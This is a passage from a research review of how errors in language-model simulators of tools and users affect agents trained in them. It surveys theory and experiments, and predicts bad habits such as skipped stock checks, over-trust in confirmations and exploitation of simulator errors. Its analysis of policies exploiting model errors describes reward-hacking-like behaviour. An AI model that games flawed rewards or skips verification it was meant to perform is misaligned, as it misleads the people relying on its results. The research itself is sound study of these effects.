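Jiang and colleagues compare choosing a policy using an imperfect model to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the noise in its data. They generated random decision problems with ten states and two actions, estimated the rules of each from a small sample, and computed the best policy under the estimated rules. As they gave later rewards more weight, the chosen policy kept improving under the estimated rules, but beyond some point it did worse under the true ones. They argue that giving later rewards more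 weight increases the number of policies that could be optimal, and so the number that could fit the errors. More data reduced the problem in their experiments, but extra rollouts from a language model simulator do not, because they contain the same errors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a simulator reverses the order of two policies, as in the third version of the lamp example. It proves that if a simulator's ranking of policies differs at all from the real environment's, the simulator must strictly reverse at least one pair, unless one of the two environments gives all policies the same value. This holds for any sufficiently rich set of policies, including the set of all nearly optimal ones. If some small change to a policy raises its simulated value but lowers its real one, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no policy has such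 a change, the two values rise and fall together and give the same ranking.

The theorem does not tell us how large the reversals are, so the paper also derives a horizon within which large ones are impossible. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε in total variation distance. For reversals of more than one point of total reward in both environments, the formula simplifies to

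H = 1 + 1/√ε.

With ε = 0.02, the safe horizon is about 8 steps, and with ε = 0.32 it is less than 3. These results cover environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, so they are only a rough guide for an agent that sees tool replies rather than the full state.

An agent may never find a reversed pair during training. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) found little sign that policies exploited model errors on Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot. A policy trained on a learned model had returns there that correlated highly with its returns in the real task, probably because the simulated rollouts were short. This is evidence against the claim in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that an optimiser "will inevitably discover and exploit the tiniest inaccuracies" of a simulator. GRPO also can only reinforce actions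 that the agent tries. An exploit that needs an unusual sequence of calls may never come up, whereas most agents will skip a check from time to time.

### Hallucinated values

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, describe another way in which impossible states can mislead an agent. Dyna is a method from 1990 that trains an agent on real steps and on additional steps from a model of the environment. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in state s. After a simulated step with reward r and next state ŝ′, it moves this estimate towards

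r + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. If ŝ′ cannot occur in reality, its own estimate is essentially arbitrary, because the agent never gets there to correct it.

The test environment, BorderWorld, is a grid surrounded by border cells that the agent can't enter. A neural network that has learned what "west" does elsewhere may predict that a step west from the edge leads into the border. Suppose untried cells start with a value estimate of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Stepping into the border then looks worth 0.9, while heading for a goal five steps away is worth only 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so the agent prefers the border.

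The researchers compared four versions of Dyna. Three of them updated the values of real states towards the values of simulated states, and all three failed when the model was imperfect. The fourth avoided such updates and did not fail. They saw the same pattern in three standard benchmarks that were not designed to show it.

GRPO does not use such estimates, so the result doesn't apply directly. A similar weakness appears when a rollout ends in a state that the real environment could not reach, such as an order for lamps that do not exist. The simulated reward for that state may be arbitrary too, and without an executor nothing corrects it.

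### Copying errors without searching for them

Supervised fine-tuning reproduces the decisions in its data, roughly as often as they occur there. It does not search for simulator errors, because it has no reward and does not compare rollouts. If half of the rollouts skip the stock check, the agent will learn to skip it about half the time. Reinforcement learning would keep pushing that share towards 0 or 100%.

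Li and colleagues had GPT-5 and o4-mini write entire rollouts, including the customer's requests, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' replies. They turned about 5,000 example conversations from airline and retail tasks into 90,000 new ones. A program repaired badly formatted calls and discarded rollouts that used unavailable tools, but it did not check whether the tools' replies were correct. They acknowledge that the data remains "bounded by the synthesizer's semantic correctness".

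Some false replies in such data are harmless. If the simulator falsely reports four lamps in stock and the agent then sells two, the agent learns to sell two lamps after reading that there are four, which is sensible. An error that stays dormant is worse. If the agent in the data orders without checking and the order seems to go well, fine-tuning teaches the agent to do the same, and nothing in the conversation shows that this was a mistake.

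The instructions used to generate training data can affect how often an agent checks its work. For office tasks, Li and colleagues told the model to list folder contents before any file operation and to verify each step. An agent trained on these rollouts may check more often than one trained on real rollouts generated without such instructions, even if the simulated folder contents are wrong.

Simulator errors again affect which rollouts are selected if a developer keeps only the successful ones for fine-tuning. In the lamp example, four rollouts with a check and one without would succeed in the real shop, so 20% of the data would skip the check. In the simulator that omits the deduction, all eight would succeed, including four that skip the check, which raises the share to 50%. If the simulator also rejects one lookup, four of the remaining seven rollouts skip the check, or 57%.

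### Habits that the errors should teach

These mechanisms imply that different simulator errors teach agents different habits. This prediction follows from how training works, but the benchmarks and theorems supporting it do not show that language-model agents acquire those habits.

*Skipped checks* should result from missing side effects. A check is worth making if

qL > c,

where q is the chance that it reveals a problem the agent can fix, L is the reward the agent would otherwise lose, and c is the cost of checking. The cost may come from a limit on the number of steps or from the risk of a false rejection. Suppose that 5% of real stock lookups reveal a shortage, that missing a shortage costs the full reward of 1, and that c is 0.02. The check is worth making, since 0.05 is more than 0.02. If the simulator omits most deductions, perhaps only 1% of lookups reveal a shortage, and the agent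 does better in simulation without them.

*Needless avoidance* should result from invented rejections. Suppose a tool completes a task in 95% of real attempts, and a clumsier method does so in 80%. If the simulator wrongly rejects more than about 16% of the tool's calls, the clumsier method succeeds more often in simulation. In the EnvSimBench example, several models rejected three valid wildlife sightings. An agent trained with such a simulator might learn to submit sightings one at a time, which is slow but harmless, or to leave some out. If every way of completing the task requires the rejected call, all rollouts fail and the agent learns nothing.

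Agents should develop *trust in confirmations* when a simulated success message is never followed by a sign that the action failed. If the simulator keeps its replies consistent, an agent that changes a reservation and then reads it again will find the change there every time, so it has little reason to keep checking. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that agents trained under idealised conditions come to expect immediate and perfect success, while real services time out or carry out only part of a request. This argument supports the prediction, but it is not a measurement.

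The EnvSimBench researchers also fine-tuned a small model to act as a simulator, training it only on calls that change the state. When they tested it on calls that fail or change nothing, it left the state unchanged in 96% of cases, but none of its replies matched those of the real tools. It tended to report successful changes where the real tools returned errors or brief acknowledgements. The paper predicts that an agent trained on such replies would "learn incorrect action-consequence associations", for example that an invalid call works.

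A simulator can also do more than the agent asked. In one EnvSimBench step, the agent requested an analysis of Toyota's stock, but the simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, reported analysing two stocks and invented results for Sony. If a task required both analyses, an agent that requested only one could still pass a test of the simulated state, and might learn that one request is enough.

A simulator's replies can be more helpful than those of the real software. In an office task from Li and colleagues, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator returned an explanation that the appointment overlapped with a lunch break. The explanation makes the task easier to learn, but an agent that gets used to such hints may investigate less when real software returns only a generic error.

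It is harder to predict how far these habits would spread. An agent might learn to skip the stock check only in shops that resemble the simulated one, which would limit the damage to similar tools. If it learns that checks in general rarely help, it could also become careless with tools that the simulator imitated perfectly.

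## Do agents trained in simulation perform worse in the real environment?

The evidence so far does not show that agents trained in simulation perform worse in the real environment. Agents usually improve on real benchmarks after training in a simulator, and in the few direct comparisons they did about as well as agents trained in the real environment, or slightly better. But these comparisons are too small to rule out moderate harm, and none varied how often the simulator got the state wrong. Experiments with simulated users show more clearly that a simulator's flaws can carry over to the agent, although simulated users do not maintain a database whose state could be wrong.

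### Direct comparisons with real training

In Simia-RL, Li and colleagues used o4-mini to simulate the environment and assign the reward. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model, already fine-tuned on simulated rollouts, with GRPO for 64 steps. The training tasks were single-application tasks from OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work. The test tasks used two or three applications and ran in the real OfficeBench software. After simulated training, success rose from 57.8% to 64.7% with two applications and from 27.3% to 34.5% with three. Training in the real software reached only 60.8% and 28.6%.

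Li and colleagues credit the simulator's more helpful error messages, such as the one about the lunch break. This is plausible, but their evidence is a single case. They could have tested this by adding similar error messages to the real software.

Chance could also explain the lead. The paper does not state the number of test tasks, but most of its percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 51 tasks with two applications and 55 with three. If those counts are right, the lead is two tasks with two applications and about three tasks with three. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, later ran another Simia model eight times on OfficeBench. Its scores had a standard deviation of 5.8 points with two applications and 4.0 with three, about the size of the lead. With three applications, the agent trained in simulation stayed ahead throughout the training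 run, but those scores are not independent evidence because they come from successive versions of the same agent.

Li and colleagues present their method as working without the environment's data, but their prompt for the office simulator includes a section with the data for the task, which many other simulators don't have. The simulator therefore didn't have to invent the files, so we can learn little from the result about simulators that do.

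In *From Word to World*, a separate team (Li et al.) compared real and simulated data for fine-tuning. One agent collected 1,000 successful rollouts in the real environment and 1,000 in the simulator, and the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. In SciWorld, the two fine-tuned agents did equally well, and an agent trained on both sets did better than either. In WebShop, the simulated data was about as effective as the real data.

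The WebShop result is more surprising, because actions from that simulator often failed on replay. The simulator also labeled which of its own rollouts were successes, so the training data probably contained some false successes. But the simulators were trained on tens of thousands of real rollouts, so the experiment does not show that developers can do without the executor. With 200 test tasks per environment, the standard error of the difference between two agents is up to 5 points, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

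*Qwen-AgentWorld* compared two agents on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents compile tables of facts from the web. One agent trained with a live search engine. The other trained in fictional worlds, where a simulator returned search results about invented facts. Both started from the same model, which had an F1 score of about 34% for individual table entries. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained with the simulator reached 50.3%, and the one trained with the real search engine reached 45.6%.

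The two agents also developed different habits. Both began by opening about 2.5 full web pages per task. The simulator was instructed to leave complete answers out of its search snippets, and the agent trained with it learned to open 4 pages. The agent trained with real search, where snippets often contain enough information, learned to open only 1.5. This is good evidence that the content of simulated replies affects how an agent uses its tools. The Qwen Team wanted the extra reading, but an agent could learn an unwanted habit from a simulator in the same way.

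| Real test | After simulated training | After real training | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeBench, two applications | 64.7% | 60.8% | Lead of about two tasks |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 34.5% | 28.6% | Lead of about three tasks |
| SciWorld | Equal | Equal | Simulator had learned from 40,000 real rollouts |
| WebShop | Similar | Similar | Simulator had learned from 70,000 real rollouts |
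| WideSearch (F1) | 50.3% | 45.6% | Searches do not change stored records |

### Gains over untrained agents

Other studies test agents before and after simulated training, without comparing them to agents trained in the real environment. These studies can show that simulated training helps, but not whether the simulation's errors make it less effective.

SIMSAT, the method in *Simulate to Generalize*, needs only the names of twelve domains, such as finance and travel. Language models generate 65 applications with 1,062 API calls and write tasks for them. GLM-5.1 both attempts the tasks as a teacher agent and simulates the applications. As the simulator, it receives the call and its specification, the task, and the earlier calls to the same application with their replies. A program checks the format of each reply, and GLM-5.1 checks whether the reply is consistent with the history. Gemini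 3.1 Pro then discards rollouts that did not solve the task, which leaves 13,506.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven Qwen models on this data and tested them on OfficeBench and AppWorld, a benchmark with nine everyday applications. Both benchmarks run real code, and neither shares an application with the training data. Every model improved on both. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 25.2% to 74.5% on AppWorld's normal tasks and from 15.4% to 65.4% on its harder ones. These scores are averages over eight runs, and the gains are far too large to be due to chance.

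Much of the improvement came from copying a capable teacher, GLM-5.1, which solves 86.5% of the normal AppWorld tasks itself. When Lee and colleagues removed GLM-5.1's written reasoning from the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's scores fell by 14 to 20.5 points across the two benchmarks. Simia's fine-tuning gains may also come partly from copying, because its rollouts were generated by stronger models too.

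The SIMSAT data also contains errors. Lee and colleagues had another language model check 26,716 simulated replies from 1,000 successful rollouts. That model rejected 4.0% of the replies, about one per rollout. Among 469 lookups whose answers depended on an earlier change, it rejected 11.3%. Agents can evidently learn a lot despite these errors, but the study does not show how much more they would have learned from correct replies.

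The Qwen Team compared simulators of different quality. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning in 4,000 simulated environments modelled on OpenClaw, an agent platform for everyday digital work such as email and scheduling. With their specially trained simulator, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model that had done worse on their simulator benchmark, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8 after training. The better simulator produced the better agent, which is consistent with simulator errors affecting training, but the experiment doesn't show which errors made the difference.

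Simulated training can also have almost no effect. On Tool Decathlon, which covers tasks in 32 applications, another Qwen agent fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after ordinary simulated training. On MCPMark, a benchmark of 127 tool-use tasks, its score rose from 21.5% to 24.6%, or about four tasks. When the simulator received detailed instructions for each task, the scores reached 36.1% and 33.8% respectively. The Qwen Team conclude that without such instructions the simulator lacked the information to give faithful replies. However, the instructions also made the environment harder, because they had the simulator inject errors and withhold intermediate results, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from accuracy.

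### A simulator with no memory

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing how state errors affect a trained agent. They repeated the whole SIMSAT procedure with a simulator whose input was only the current call and its specification. Without the earlier calls, such a simulator may return a shopping cart that still contains a steak the agent has just removed.

All seven models did worse with this data than with the normal SIMSAT data on all four sets of test tasks. The table shows the results for two of the models.

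| Test and agent | Untrained | Simulator without memory | Simulator with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld normal, Qwen3-8B | 20.2% | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| AppWorld normal, Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| OfficeBench two applications, Qwen3-8B | 63.2% | 58.4% | 78.2% |
| OfficeBench two applications, Qwen3.5-9B | 68.6% | 71.8% | 79.2% |

On AppWorld, the simulator without memory, which keeps no state, still produced 91% of the gain for Qwen3-8B and 68% for Qwen3.5-9B. On OfficeBench, however, data from this simulator left Qwen3-8B worse than before training, while data from the simulator with memory raised its score by 15 points.

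This is evidence that the agent is harmed when the simulator loses track of the state, but it does not isolate the effect of silent errors. A simulator with no memory often contradicts itself visibly, and the teacher agent may respond by repeating calls or giving up. The final filter may also have removed more rollouts than in the normal procedure, or different ones. Under silent divergence, the simulator's replies would stay consistent, so the filter would have no contradictions to detect.

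SynthAgent, one of the datasets that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, comes from a simulator that stores the reply to each call within a task. When the agent repeats a call, the simulator returns the stored reply, even if the agent has changed the record in between. In the lamp shop, a second stock lookup would still return four lamps, however many the agent had sold. Fine-tuning on this data lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on the normal AppWorld tasks from 25.2% to 14.7% but raised its OfficeBench scores slightly. SynthAgent's tasks and tools also differ from SIMSAT's, so the stored replies may not have caused the drop.

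### Overfitting to a simulated user

The harm is clearest in studies where the simulator plays the user. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin et al., 2026) describes a failure called *simulator collapse*, in which a language model playing a user tends to react in one typical way, although real people would react in many. An agent trained against it learns narrow strategies that work on this typical reaction but transfer poorly to other simulators and to real users.

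Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the simulator writes out several possible responses and the system draws one of them, which makes unusual reactions more common. In *Co-Training*, the agent trains against a population of simulators that are also learning, so that it cannot specialise in the behaviour of one. The researchers tested both methods on persuasion, customer service and cooperation tasks. Compared with training against a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% and Co-Training by up to 14%. A study with real users found similar gains.

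*LOGIGEN* (2026) compared two agents trained with simulated users. The same model played both users, but at a low temperature for one agent and a high temperature for the other. A lower temperature makes a model's replies more predictable. The agent with the more predictable user learned faster and earned higher rewards in training, but its performance deteriorated in later tests, which included a user played by a different model, while the other agent's held up.

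In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on people. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user and keeping the judges and scoring rules the same. One simulator was a general-purpose model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots.

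In the study, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, comparing replies from two assistants at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons (95% interval 46.5–54.9%), so this training had no detectable benefit. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained assistant in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the assistant trained with the role-playing user in 57.3%.

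The results looked very different in the simulator. When the role-playing model played the user, the assistant trained with it improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, nearly matching the 88.7 scored by the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. When the fine-tuned model played the user, the two assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. In a similar comparison, which gave the role-playing user a real opening message, the gap between the assistants grew over the conversation with the fine-tuned user but stayed roughly constant with the role-playing user. Testing an agent in the simulator it was trained in can therefore hide both the weakness and its growth over a conversation.

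When Suh and colleagues replaced the role-playing model with newer ones, the largest of which had more than twice as many parameters, the assistants did not improve significantly. Making the fine-tuned user larger did help. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. Replacing GPT-5.5 as the training user with a specially trained 9-billion-parameter model raised the agent's average score from 26.10 to 29.54, and the agent improved with each of the nine simulated users in the test. Because those test users were also models, only the studies by Suh and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues show what happens with people.

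These studies show that a simulator's errors can affect the agent's policy, but they don't show that errors in hidden state do. A simulated user has no executor, so no program defines the correct next message and no database can diverge from the true one. If the simulated user is too cooperative, that is visible in the messages the agent reads, whereas a silent error may never reach the agent.

### Simulators that leave out failure

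Robotics offers a closer parallel to the missing deduction in the lamp shop. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks that predict how a walking robot moves. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings they had not been trained on, but useless for training. They had learned from 10,000 recorded steps of walking without a single fall, so they had never learned to predict one.

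In these simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. Outside them, the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes. Training had also led the policies into movements 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original researchers' policy, and the simulators' accuracy on the recordings did not show how accurate they would be for such movements. A language model simulating an environment could fail similarly if it was trained mostly on tool calls that succeed. But these simulators predict physical motion, and once a robot falls, their errors are much easier to notice than a wrong account balance.

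An environment run by ordinary code can also harm an agent if it leaves out behaviour. Microsoft's Echoverse is a set of 12 such environments for agents that operate a computer. According to Collab365's *Microsoft tests agents in deeper simulated workplace environments*, training in them raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 36.5% to 67.1%, while shallow versions of the same sites hurt performance. The shallow versions were probably self-consistent, but they may have failed to teach the agent because they contained too little of what happens on a real site.

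### How both results can hold

Training in simulation can improve an agent overall and still teach it some bad habits. Many of an untrained agent's mistakes have little to do with the state of the environment. For example, it may write calls in the wrong format, choose the wrong tool, or fail to finish.

Two sets of OfficeBench scores for Qwen3-8B show how much the measured gain from simulated training can depend on the test setup. In the Simia study, the untrained model solved 3.9% of tasks with two applications and none with three, because it got stuck in long, repetitive reasoning. After fine-tuning on simulated rollouts, it solved 58.8% and 29.1%. Lee and colleagues measured 63.2% and 32.7% for the untrained model, and 61.3% and 31.1% after they fine-tuned it on the Simia data. In their setup, the model worked properly from the start, and fine-tuning brought no gain. Simulated rollouts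 can teach a model to stop reasoning repetitively even if half of the stored records are wrong.

Short tasks also have few later steps that an error in the simulator's record could affect. Simia-RL trained on tasks with a single application, and if the agent finishes after editing a file, an error in the simulated file can't affect any later step. A simulator's better explanations may also offset some of the harm from its mistakes. The final score combines both effects, so state errors could do considerable harm even when there is a small net gain.

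Finally, success rates can change little even when an agent drops a habit completely. In the earlier example, a stock lookup reveals a shortage 5% of the time, so an agent that never checks stock would lose at most 5 percentage points of success. That is about five of the 106 OfficeBench tasks that the Simia scores imply, and only if shortages are as common in the benchmark. If the benchmark has no shortages, the agent that skips the lookup may score higher because it uses fewer steps.

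A flawed simulated user has a more immediate effect, since the assistant has to respond to every message it writes, but the harm depends on the task. In a separate benchmark of real conversations, Suh and colleagues found the largest differences between their assistants in creative writing, role playing and editing, and no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Where a task has a definite answer, the assistant's ability probably matters more than how realistic the simulated user was in training.

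### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained matched agents at several known rates of silent error. A first experiment could replace the language model simulator with a working executor, such as the database in τ-bench, and add a small program that sometimes drops one of the updates after a successful call. The agent would still receive the usual confirmation, but later lookups would read the database without that update.

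| Training environment | What goes wrong | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Intact executor | Nothing | The baseline |
| Random omissions | Updates go missing at random, in 2%, 6% or 30% of calls that change the state | Whether more silent errors do more harm |
| Systematic omissions | The same side effects go missing every time, at the same overall rates | Whether the pattern matters more than the rate |
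| False rejections | The environment refuses valid calls, at the same overall rates | How silent errors compare with visible ones |
| Language model simulator | Its own mistakes, which the executor records | Whether the other results apply to real simulators |

Every agent would start from the same model and train on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The researcher would run each condition once with rewards from the altered database and once with rewards from an intact copy that receives the same calls. This would separate the effects of false rewards and false observations. After training, all agents would act in the intact executor.

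Besides success, the tests should measure how often the agent looks up a balance before spending it or rereads a record after changing it, and whether it avoids a tool that wrongly rejected its calls in training. Tasks could come in pairs that look the same to the agent at first, with enough stock in one and a shortage in the other. An agent that has stopped checking would still succeed at the first task but fail at the second. Similar pairs with unfamiliar tools would show whether the agent skips checks with those tools too.

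If silent errors bias agents as Liu and colleagues suspect, agents should do fewer lookups as omissions become more frequent, and systematic omissions should have a larger effect than random ones. If agents do lookups as often after training with 30% omissions as after training in the intact executor, the suspicion would be wrong, at least for these tasks.

The comparison should use each agent's success rate, not just how much that rate drops when conditions get worse. In one test in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained with weak simulated users had a smaller drop than other agents when tested with a weak user instead of a strong one, but only because they had done worse with the strong user.

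Measuring behaviour would also take fewer rollouts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 50% to 45%, a researcher needs about 1,600 independent test rollouts per condition. Detecting a drop from 50% to 30% in the share of rollouts with a stock lookup would take only about 90. Both measurements need several training runs per condition, because two agents trained in the same environment can differ.

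## How can a simulator be kept closer to the executor?

The most reliable way to prevent silent errors is to keep the state in ordinary code and use the language model only to write that code or word the replies. Where this is impossible, developers can give the simulator more information or train it on real interactions. These measures often improve the simulator's replies, but there is only weak evidence that they improve the underlying state, and in one experiment it got worse.

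### The state and the code in the prompt

The simplest change is to give the simulator the current records and the tool's code at every step and ask for a list of changes to the records, as in EnvSimBench. Liu and colleagues propose this format for building simulators as well as testing them. In the lamp shop, the simulator would be given the stock of four and the order for three, so it would not need to search the conversation for the starting count. It would only have to write that the stock is now one and that order A1 exists. Records not on the list stay unchanged, so the simulator is less likely to garble an unrelated address while processing the order.

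The benchmark showed that many updates still go wrong in this format. In training, the records would also contain the simulator's own earlier mistakes. Liu and colleagues write that their approach substantially reduces hallucination, but they do not report how the same models perform with only a transcript, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Web page simulators also often predict only the changes, because a page can fill thousands of tokens and a click usually alters only a few elements. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li et al.) describes a comparison in which free-text descriptions of the changes worked about as well as full pages over short horizons but degraded fastest over longer ones. A formal list of changes that a program applies leaves less room for interpretation than free text.

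The records must also fit in the prompt. Liu and colleagues' training examples peak near 5,000 tokens, including the tool's code. The airline database in τ-bench has 2,000 reservations, which would take 200,000 tokens at 100 tokens each. A developer would have to select the relevant records for every call and might leave out one that the call should change.

If the tool's code is complete, running it takes less compute and is more accurate than having a model imitate it. The format therefore makes most sense where the code cannot run, for example because it depends on a service the developer cannot reach.

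### A simulator trained on correct updates

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on steps recorded from real tool code, none of them from the benchmark's 167 environments. The main version was trained on 1,000 failing calls, 1,000 successful calls that change nothing, 2,000 simple updates and 2,230 complex ones. It got 45.3% of all new states right, compared with 42.3% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the best of the large models and about a hundred times its size. The lead is 12 of 400 steps, or 7 if the larger model reasons before answering.

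| Changes to the state | Best large model, CM | Fine-tuned model, CM | Fine-tuned model, FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 80% | 96% |
| 2 | 28% | 36% | 88% |
| 3 | 36% | 44% | 92% |
| 4 | 30% | 40% | 98% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| 6 | 8% | 8% | 74% |
| 7–12 | 28% | 12% | 30% |

The small model does better than every large model on steps with one to four changes, but fails almost completely at five and six. At five changes, 94% of its replies are right but only 2% of its states are, so at least 92% of these steps are silent errors, with a right reply and a wrong state. None of the six large models with known silent-error rates exceeded 88% at any number of changes. Over all state-changing steps, the small model's silent-error rate is at least 52%.

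A smaller training run shows how such a gap can arise. The published scores, weighted by group size, imply that the base model matched 30% of the replies and 22% of the states on state-changing steps. After training on 5,000 examples, it matched 75% of the replies but only 14% of the states, so silent errors rose from at most 30% of these steps to more than 61%. Overall CM still rose from 29.5% to 35.0%, because the model had learned to leave the state alone when nothing should change. A developer who looked only at the overall averages would have concluded that the simulator had improved.

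The mix of training examples had a strong effect. The version trained only on state-changing calls had the highest overall CM, 47.5%, even though it got every reply to other calls wrong. The main version matched 78% of the replies to those calls.

Adding written reasoning to the training examples had no consistent effect. When the 5,000 examples included a step-by-step derivation of the update, CM fell from 35.0% to 30.3% with full fine-tuning but rose from 31.8% to 33.5% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

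Liu and colleagues tested the small model in the pipeline that generates EnvScaler's environments, where it replaced several large models. The pipeline keeps an environment if its pass accuracy is at least 0.85. With the small model, it kept 204 environments, up from 191, and costs fell by over 90%. Liu and colleagues call this test circular because the cases in the quality filter resemble the model's training data. The higher count also does not show that the environments are better, since a more lenient filter would also raise the count.

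### Rewarding replies that lead to the same action

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every word of the executor's reply the same weight, although only a few words may affect what the agent does next. So Huang and colleagues trained simulators with BehR, which scores how much a simulated reply changes the probability of the agent's recorded next action. They started from the simulators in *From Word to World*, which had already been trained on real rollouts. For each recorded step, the simulator wrote five replies, and GRPO made the ones with better scores more likely. The researchers raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 because at 1.0 the five replies were nearly identical, which left GRPO no differences to learn from. A typical run took about two days on eight A100 GPUs.

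The table shows the pairwise CR, the share of an agent's real successes that also succeed on replay, for the simulators based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Agent | WebShop, before | WebShop, after | TextWorld, before | TextWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.483 | 0.678 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

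The largest gain is for Qwen3-8B on WebShop, where 14 of its 29 successful real runs also succeeded on replay, up from 10. For Qwen3-32B, the gain is a single task. Huang and colleagues also trained a control simulator in the same way but rewarded it for matching the real reply's words. With that simulator, only 9 of Qwen3-8B's successful runs also succeeded on replay, so additional training alone does not explain the gain.

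Qwen3-8B also served as the reference agent, the fixed model that computes BehR. When Huang and colleagues used Ministral-3-8B instead, Qwen3-8B's pairwise CR on WebShop stayed at 0.345, but Qwen3-32B's rose to 0.576. The best reference agent varies by tested agent, with no obvious pattern.

Across all 16 combinations of environment, simulator and agent, including those with simulators based on Llama 3.1, pairwise CR rose in 13 and fell in none. Huang and colleagues calculate a probability of about 0.0002 that chance would produce such a one-sided result. Their test treats the combinations as independent, but the 16 results come from only four BehR simulators, each trained once and tested with four agents. The same test on four independent results would give a probability of 0.125 even if all four were improvements.

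Training with BehR also made the TextWorld simulator less likely to overstate how well weak agents perform. The share of tasks that Qwen3-0.6B solved only in the simulator fell from 42.5% to 9.5%, and Qwen3-1.7B's share fell from 34.5% to 17.0%. The much stronger Qwen3-32B still succeeded in 99.5% of simulated runs, but only 52% succeeded on replay, up from 49%.

Because BehR scores only replies, it cannot correct silent errors directly. Training also used recorded real histories, so the simulator, unlike Talvitie's self-correcting model, never had to continue from its own mistakes.

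### Real observations and more varied rollouts

Some errors come from missing information, which better training cannot supply. In *From Word to World*, the WebShop simulator had to invent search results, and GPT-4o's CR rose from 56% to nearly 100% when Li and colleagues supplied real ones. They report this for only one agent, but the size of the rise suggests that invented products caused most of that agent's failures.

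Real lookups are easy to combine with a simulator only if the agent's actions do not affect the results. In the lamp shop, the real stock would still be four after a simulated order for three, so a live lookup would return the same wrong count as a simulator that failed to deduct the order. The developer would have to copy the records at the start and update the copy after every order, and those updates would again have to be correct.

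Written instructions are another source of real information. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo et al., 2025) gave three language models tutorials for the websites and desktop software they had to simulate. The tutorials raised the share of the models' plans that agreed with the correct procedure from 50–65% to 85–95%. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the correct procedures came from tutorials. A simulator can learn from a tutorial how to cancel an order, but not how many lamps are in stock.

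More real rollouts improve the simulator's accuracy up to a point that depends on the environment. In *From Word to World*, one-step accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 rollouts for the three text games and at roughly 70,000 for WebShop. On StableToolBench, a broad collection of tool calls, accuracy was still improving at 160,000 examples.

The agents that produce the training rollouts also matter, since weaker agents act differently from GPT-4o. To test this, Li and colleagues trained two SciWorld simulators on 4,000 rollouts each, one using only GPT-4o and the other using equal shares from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. For GPT-4o-mini, which contributed to neither set, CR rose from 0.49 with the first simulator to 0.81 with the second, or from about 12 successful replays to 20.

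Other agents did worse with the mixed data. CR fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude, even though the mixed data included Claude's own rollouts. The average replay success of the four agents outside the training data hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%, but their average success in the simulator rose from 25.9% to 43.5%, compared with a real success rate of 37.2%.

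The simulator trained only on GPT-4o had therefore missed many successes. In at least 9% of these agents' runs on average, the other simulator reported a success that failed on replay. False successes could be worse than missed ones for a developer who wants to train agents on the simulator's rewards, because they reward actions that do not work.

### Letting code keep the state

In all of these methods, a language model still carries out the updates. A more thorough change is to have the model write a program in advance that carries them out instead. *EnvScaler* (2026), which describes the system behind EnvSimBench's executors, takes this approach because simulation by a language model is prone to hallucination and inconsistency and lacks "persistent state management".

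*Agent World Model* (2026) builds each environment around a database. Its pipeline takes a scenario and a set of tasks and generates a SQLite database filled with sample data, Python tools that read and change it, and the checks that determine the reward. In a lamp shop built this way, an order for three lamps would run a database command that sets the stock to one, and the next lookup would read the same entry. According to Li and colleagues' survey, the method has produced more than 1,000 environments, and training in them with GRPO improved agents' performance on BFCLv3, a tool-use benchmark, and on unfamiliar tasks.

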